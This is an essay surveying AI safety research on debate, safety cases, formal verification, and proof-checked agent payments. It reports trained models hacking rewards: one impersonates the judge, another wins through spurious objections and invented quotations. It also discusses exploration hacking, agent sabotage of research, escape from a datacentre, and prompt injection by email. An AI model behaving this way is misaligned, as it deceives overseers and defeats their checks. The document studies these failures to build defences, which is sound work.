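*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the premise that the judge is reliable, using human judges. The 507 participants judged disputes about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in regular service. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

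With a single judge, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. These improvements are real, but guessing would be right half the time, and Barnes and colleagues had aimed for more than 90%. On related questions the debate didn't mention, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to these questions, but the rise was not statistically significant.

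Developers can't afford a human judge for every training example and would have to use models for most of them, but AI judges had mixed results. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

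### Training models to win debates

A judge who does well in a single debate may do worse after the debaters have trained for thousands of rounds to win that judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, which the model wrote in the role of Alice. In the debate version, the same model, in the role of Bob, first wrote a critique of the solution. If Alice received a reward of r, Bob received 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

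| What decided the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Later in training, Alice's accuracy without a critic fell while the judge's approval rose, a failure called reward hacking. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

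Bob did not become honest, however. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because finding fault earned him more reward. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They discuss similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

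These experiments test whether training leads to the honest play that Irving and colleagues hoped for. The 2018 rules let both debaters defend the same answer, but here, if Alice is right, Bob can earn a reward only by misleading the judge. The rules are a less plausible explanation for another result. When the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, he learned only slowly. He could learn to recognise correct solutions, so refuting a lie to this judge was evidently not easy.

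More rounds helped in one case, when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best when Alice could answer Bob's critique, although Bob had begun to invent quotations and Alice replied in capital letters. With the ordinary judge, they found no advantage in a rebuttal, consistent with Elasky and colleagues' results.

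None of the 2026 experiments used prover-estimator debate, and none used debates long enough for a debater to hide a flaw in the way Barnes and Christiano described. The premise that human trials cast the most doubt on therefore remains the least tested in experiments with models.

### A safety case with a theorem inside it

Even a perfect debate theorem would not show that a particular AI system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this sketch, the system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in a sealed datacentre for, say, 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The main concern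 is that it will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The case has four key claims, each of which depends on further premises.

| Key claim | Premise | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game well | Good players exist that need only realistic computing power | A proof |
| | Training has settled down | Diminishing returns and a check that outputs look reasonable |
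| | It has settled on the best strategies, with no model holding back | No reliable method yet |
| Playing well means answering correctly | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof |
| | Step-by-step arguments can establish the truth on these topics | Theoretical arguments |
| | Human judges, and the models that imitate them, make no large systematic errors | Trial debates and tests of the models' ability to deceive |
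| | Small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion | None yet |
| Behaviour stays similar in use | Debate training continues throughout deployment | A check that the company has set it up correctly |
| Occasional errors do no serious harm | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation from the error rate |

Only two of the nine premises need a proof. The prover-estimator theorem, which was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote, is meant to prove both. No theorem about debate could show that a company has configured its training correctly or that its human judges are unbiased.

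The largest gap is the premise that no model deliberately avoids a winning strategy. A model might do this with an argument it doesn't want people to learn about, for example, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, including training Bob further against a fixed Alice to see whether Alice's reward falls, but they say they don't currently know how to rule it out.

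The last premise depends on numbers that someone would have to estimate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them are bad. It can then use about ten bad actions to sabotage the paper, and Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that it uses them as cleverly as possible. The company is safe if successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if one forged result is enough.

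Kenton and colleagues' training results and Carro and colleagues' trials both bear on the premise about judges, and neither is very reassuring. Human judges improved but were still often wrong, and a trained critic exploited an AI judge as soon as the rules allowed. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal when the answer can be checked, while the sketch is about research questions whose answers often can't be checked.

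*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers tend to write one afterwards to justify deployment. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to some others, because the sketch specifies the training method and the datacentre before any such system exists. But of its three threats, the sketch works through only research sabotage in detail, and leaves malicious code and escape from the datacentre for later.

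Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, although they hope better ones will strengthen it. They limit it to settings where a few bad actions can't do much damage, because continued training corrects a model only after it has made a mistake. A developer would need a guarantee about every action for an AI system that could cause a disaster with a single one, and an average error rate can't provide that.

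## Proofs about deployed systems: guaranteed safe AI and the record of verified software

Ordinary testing can't guarantee that an AI system will never take a disastrous action, because testers may miss the one input that matters. OpenAI tested ChatGPT extensively for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to argue that developers of powerful AI should have to show that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.

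### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. If it cannot find a proof, the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

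Suppose an AI model translates a program from C, where memory errors are common, into Rust, which prevents most of them. One function averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. The specification requires the Rust version to return the same result as the C version for every permitted input, and to have none of a list of security flaws. The world model states which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1 billion, their sum is at most 2 billion, which fits in a standard 32-bit integer (maximum 2,147,483,647), so both versions return the correct average. If another program later supplies two inputs of 1.5 billion, the sum no longer fits and the two versions may behave differently. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the inputs is now false.

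Dalrymple and colleagues also describe much harder tasks.

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities | Same behaviour as the original, with no listed security flaws |
| Driving a car | Other road users, the weather and the car's own parts | A ranked set of driving rules, and a smaller core set for unforeseen situations |
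| Diagnosing disease | The human body and environmental causes of disease | Precise diagnoses and effective treatment advice |

The car would also need a monitor that checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold as it drives, and switches to a backup system if they don't. For a general chatbot, even the specification is hard to write, because "never give harmful advice" has no agreed mathematical definition and whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute may work well until a capable system optimises for it and finds the cases where it differs from real harm.

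Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for possible errors in the world model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and a car makes ten decisions a second. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 99.9% for the first 100 seconds but only 37% for 28 hours of driving. The car may be much safer than the proof guarantees, since most errors in a model don't cause a crash.

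### A change of plan at ARIA

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has run Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas, since 2024. David Dalrymple led it at first. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The agency hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

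The plan has since changed, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. AI progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools with which AI agents can write and check formal models and proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also seemed less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Later applications may include power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. By May, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all of it for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

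Much of the programme's effort now goes into verifying things that AI systems produce, such as software, instead of a powerful AI system as a whole. This goal is more modest and more achievable, because engineers can often write down what a piece of software should do. Ammann expects that as AI agents take over the proofs, people will increasingly need to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes to tools that help people examine those. According to Ammann, how much the programme can gain from AI agents still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

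### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but not that the hardware would work or that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

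Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed machines that make DNA only after a proof that it is safe. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A full-body simulation would also need accurate starting data. In 2024, researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of storage.

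Specifications can also miss harms. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a rule that a chatbot must produce only true statements and authentic images would not prevent misinformation.

Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers can design systems whose safety can be verified, which is also how defenders of verification answer the halting problem. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in that theory. Another commenter doubted that this would help, because someone who knew only quantum field theory could not have predicted how water freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a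 molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which would make verification easy. AI has since gone well beyond that, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But Dickson's main objections are about models and data, which a better theorem prover doesn't supply.

A reader complained that Dickson attacked an implausibly broad version of the DNA proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of bodies. The correction is fair, and such a machine would be useful. But it would not stop someone from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list, and new pathogens are a large part of what people fear from advanced AI.

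The same trade-off arises with software. Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example by proving that a program has no security holes. A commenter who favours such proofs thought this realistic, but saw no way to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Such a proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Another commenter pointed out that an AI system could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a very large problem.

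Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to people who think the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system that can carry out elaborate plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so adequate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because someone planning an attack has to predict one route to success, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The model inside the AI system might also be one that no person can check. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

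### Four levels, with a gap between each

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts that formal methods are useful but thinks many papers claim too much for them. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels at which a guarantee can fail. A lift is a simple example.

| Level | In the lift | What could go wrong before the next level |
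|---|---|---|
| Property | The lift never moves with its doors open | The specification overlooks that the lift coasts briefly after the motor stops |
| Specification | The motor runs only while the door sensor reads "closed" | The program checks the sensor too seldom |
| Implementation | The program in the lift's controller | The sensor jams on "closed" |
| Reality | The lift and its passengers | |

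Formal verification is best at showing that an implementation meets its specification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't solve the remaining problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to show that the model matches reality. It might be more useful to list the possible threats and ask directly whether each is serious. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to examine the assumptions, so the disagreement is partly about whether writing them in a formal language is worth the effort. It seems clearly worthwhile for translating code, where the assumptions are short and precise, but much less so for a general assistant, whose assumptions would include a theory of human behaviour.

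Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks far too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, well beyond what current tools can usefully handle. One alternative is to leave the network unverified and check each of its outputs, which Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow. Another is to replace the network with verified code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a method that extracts the algorithm a network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code, and proves the code correct. His example, which he calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers. He would nevertheless make it illegal to deploy artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

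Hatfield-Dodds expects some unverified systems to remain in use, because machine learning will keep outperforming handwritten code at the tasks it does best. Building only verified tools and no agents would not be enough either, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

### Proving that the risk is small

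He, Fan and colleagues (2025) defend a middle position between proof and ordinary testing in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. They consider it impractical to prove that a self-driving car will never crash. Proofs that cover every possibility also tend to make a system too cautious. For example, a pedestrian might step off the kerb at any moment, so a car with such a proof would have to crawl past every bus stop. The paper instead proposes to prove that the risk is below an agreed threshold and then keep lowering the threshold.

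They define the remaining risk as the average of f(x) over the scenarios x that the system will meet, where f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. This average is the system's failure rate, p, and statistical methods can bound it. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. So 3/p successful trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

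For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues mention a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items, which takes about 30,000 successful trials to establish. For aircraft, the threshold is one failure in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, to establish by testing alone. Engineers can reach such figures sooner by combining parts. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But fog might make both fail at once, and the true failure rate would then be much higher than calculated.

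Simulation can supply many more trials, but only if each scenario is as common in simulation as in reality. Suppose a car crashes on one icy journey in 10,000 and never otherwise. If 1% of real journeys are icy but only 0.1% of simulated ones are, the simulation underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. For conditions that depend on the system's own behaviour, such as people trying to trick it, He and colleagues would assume the worst case that laws and specialist knowledge make plausible.

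Dalrymple and colleagues' definition already accepts limits on the probability of failure, which addresses part of Dickson's criticism. Dickson says that most advocates want guarantees of zero failures, and considers estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson would call the engineers' calculations estimates, and people still sensibly rely on them.

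### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Engineers have used formally verified software for long enough to see how it fails. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine breaks down. Such systems are hard to build correctly, and the proofs were supposed to show that these three were correct.

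Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were meant to provide. All of them were where verified parts met unverified ones, according to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) quoted on a mailing list. They were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system.

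The proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking. Known bugs in unverified distributed systems often do affect the protocols, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The failures came from false assumptions about everything else.

*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can require too little or too much. Suppose a customer's computer sends a bank an instruction to transfer £10, the network drops the bank's reply, and the computer sends the instruction again. If the specification doesn't require the bank to carry out each instruction at most once, a program can meet it and still transfer £20.

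In the same thread, Jones (2017) objected that a comparison with ordinary software proves little, and that one should ask which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money and effort. We can't tell from Fonseca and colleagues' study, since verification is expensive and a team that spent as much on testing might also have found the protocol bugs. The objection may matter less now that AI systems can write many of the proofs, but checking specifications and shim layers still takes money and effort.

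### What the seL4 proofs assume

The best-known verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Its developers proved that its C code meets an abstract specification. The article *seL4* states that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct.

They have since removed some of these assumptions. The proof now extends to the machine code on some platforms, so users of a verified configuration no longer need to trust the compiler, as seL4's website explains. The main remaining assumptions appear in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

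- The small amount of handwritten assembly code is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- The code that manages the processor's caches and its table of memory addresses is correct and does not otherwise affect the kernel.
- The boot code sets the system up correctly.

The developers have reviewed the low-level code thoroughly by hand and believe that all of it could in principle be verified. The assumption about hardware is different, because no proof can rule out a faulty chip. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, and real hardware has others, such as small differences in timing.

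Under these assumptions, the proofs rule out classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, a frequent cause of security holes. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann cites this result as a reason for starting with cybersecurity. The result is good evidence because the attackers could exploit false assumptions as well as errors in the proof. But downloading seL4 doesn't automatically give someone a verified system. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the developers have not verified every configuration, and that the design of the rest of the system matters too.

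### Certificates for neural networks

Even a complete proof about a neural network may be about a slightly different network from the one that runs. A common kind of certificate shows that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Suppose a tiny network reports a stop sign if its score, 3a − 2b, is positive, where a and b are the brightness of two points in an image. If an image scores 0.8 and each brightness can change by at most 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It stays at least 0.3, so the network still reports a stop sign. For larger networks, a verifier calculates such limits layer by layer.

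This reasoning uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. If a network adds and subtracts numbers this large, its actual score may be zero where the proof guarantees at least 0.3, and the order in which the hardware does the sums can change the result. Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions which treat a computer's numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant to the actual system. That is too strong for a network whose rounding errors are small. If rounding can change the score by at most 0.001, a guaranteed minimum of 0.3 only drops to 0.299. But the verifier must also prove that limit on rounding for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers.

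Another kind of certificate concerns a system that a neural network controls, such as a power grid. To prove that the system settles down, engineers look for a quantity that always shrinks as it runs, much as friction reduces the energy of a pendulum. Such a quantity is hard to find but much easier to check, so Ammann suggests training a neural network to find it and having a small trusted program check it.

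Rounding affects these certificates too. Suppose a controller reduces a temperature error by 10% at every step. In exact arithmetic, the error approaches zero. But if the controller rounds to the nearest hundredth of a degree, an error of 0.04 becomes 0.036, which rounds back to 0.04, so the error stops shrinking. The claim that the error always shrinks is then false, but an engineer could instead claim that the error falls below 0.1 degrees and stays there, which is probably enough.

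### Payments that stay within budget

An example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) shows many of these difficulties. A family hires a travel company's AI agent to book a three-night trip for at most €2,000, including fees. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favor hotels that pay its company a commission. The agent therefore runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials and the family's passport. For each tool use, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract in every case the tool's model allows. The Airlock checks the proof, then carries out the action or refuses it.

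This has the same three parts as the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, on a much smaller scale. The models of the tools are the world model, the contract's clauses are the specification, and the Airlock is the verifier. Nobody needs to verify the agent itself. If a malicious email tells it to send the passport to a stranger, the agent can't prove that the stranger is an approved recipient, so the Airlock blocks the action.

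The Airlock keeps a ledger to stay within budget. Before it asks the payment provider to approve a payment, it records the payment's maximum amount. If it waited for receipts instead, the agent could start two payments of €1,200 before the first receipt arrived, and each would appear to fit the budget. The Airlock never removes or lowers an entry, even if the request seems to have failed, because the charge may still arrive.

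Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the recorded total never exceeds the budget, whatever the agent does. But the amount charged can differ from the amount recorded. If the agent books three nights and the provider adds a 5% fee on top of each limit, the charges could exceed the budget even though the recorded total does not.

| Night | Maximum in the ledger | Actual charge with the fee |
|---|---|---|
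| First | €900 | €945.00 |
| Second | €600 | €630.00 |
| Third | €450 | €472.50 |
| Total | €1,950 | €2,047.50 |

Every proof is valid and the ledger is within budget, yet the family has paid €47.50 too much. To rule this out, one needs to know that for each payment

actual charge ≤ limit set at the provider ≤ amount in the ledger.

Adding up all the payments shows that the family's spending is at most the ledger's total, which is at most €2,000. The first inequality fails because the fee can push spending above the ledger's total. If everyone knows about the fee in advance, the Airlock can record each limit plus 5%. The first two nights then take up €1,575, and the agent can only prove that the third fits if its limit is about €404 or less.

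The proof that the ledger stays within budget relies on four assumptions: the proof checker is sound, the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do to the records, the Airlock's own routines satisfy the contract, and the Airlock runs as designed. Independent proof checkers can support the first, and remote attestation lets both parties confirm which software is running. Concluding that the family's real spending also stays within budget requires several more assumptions.

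| Further assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger is accurate at the start | The account has earlier charges still to come | A new account, or a check of the old one |
| The Airlock records each payment before requesting it | A programming error reverses the order | A proof about the Airlock's code |
| Only the Airlock can start payments | Someone else has the account's password | A review of access rights, and confirmation that the provider rejects other requests |
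| The provider never charges more than the limit | It adds a fee | The provider's written commitment, test payments and regular checks of its statements |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It finds another connection to the internet | An isolated environment, and attempts by testers to break out of it |
| The contract protects what the family cares about | The flight and the hotel are for different dates | People reviewing examples of trips that the contract would allow |

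A proof can support only some of these. Test payments can show that extra fees are rare. If 3,000 test payments produce none, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 payments would have a fee, as long as later payments resemble the tests. The provider might change its prices the next day, so the family would also want the provider's written commitment and a way to recover the money. Compensation can make up for an overcharge of €47.50, but it can't undo the disclosure of a passport. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who answers for each assumption and which risks they have accepted.

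The last assumption in the table is the hardest to support. Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI models to search for trips that meet every clause but that the family would hate, so the parties can correct the contract before signing. Some clauses rely on judgement, such as the one requiring each hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model chosen in advance. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model, and the proof would then correctly establish that the rating is high enough.

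Ciliberto and colleagues checked their main results in Lean but left a practical evaluation to later work. That evaluation would need to test whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether the contracts match what people want. It would need to count completed trips as well as violations, because an Airlock that refused every request would never exceed the budget.
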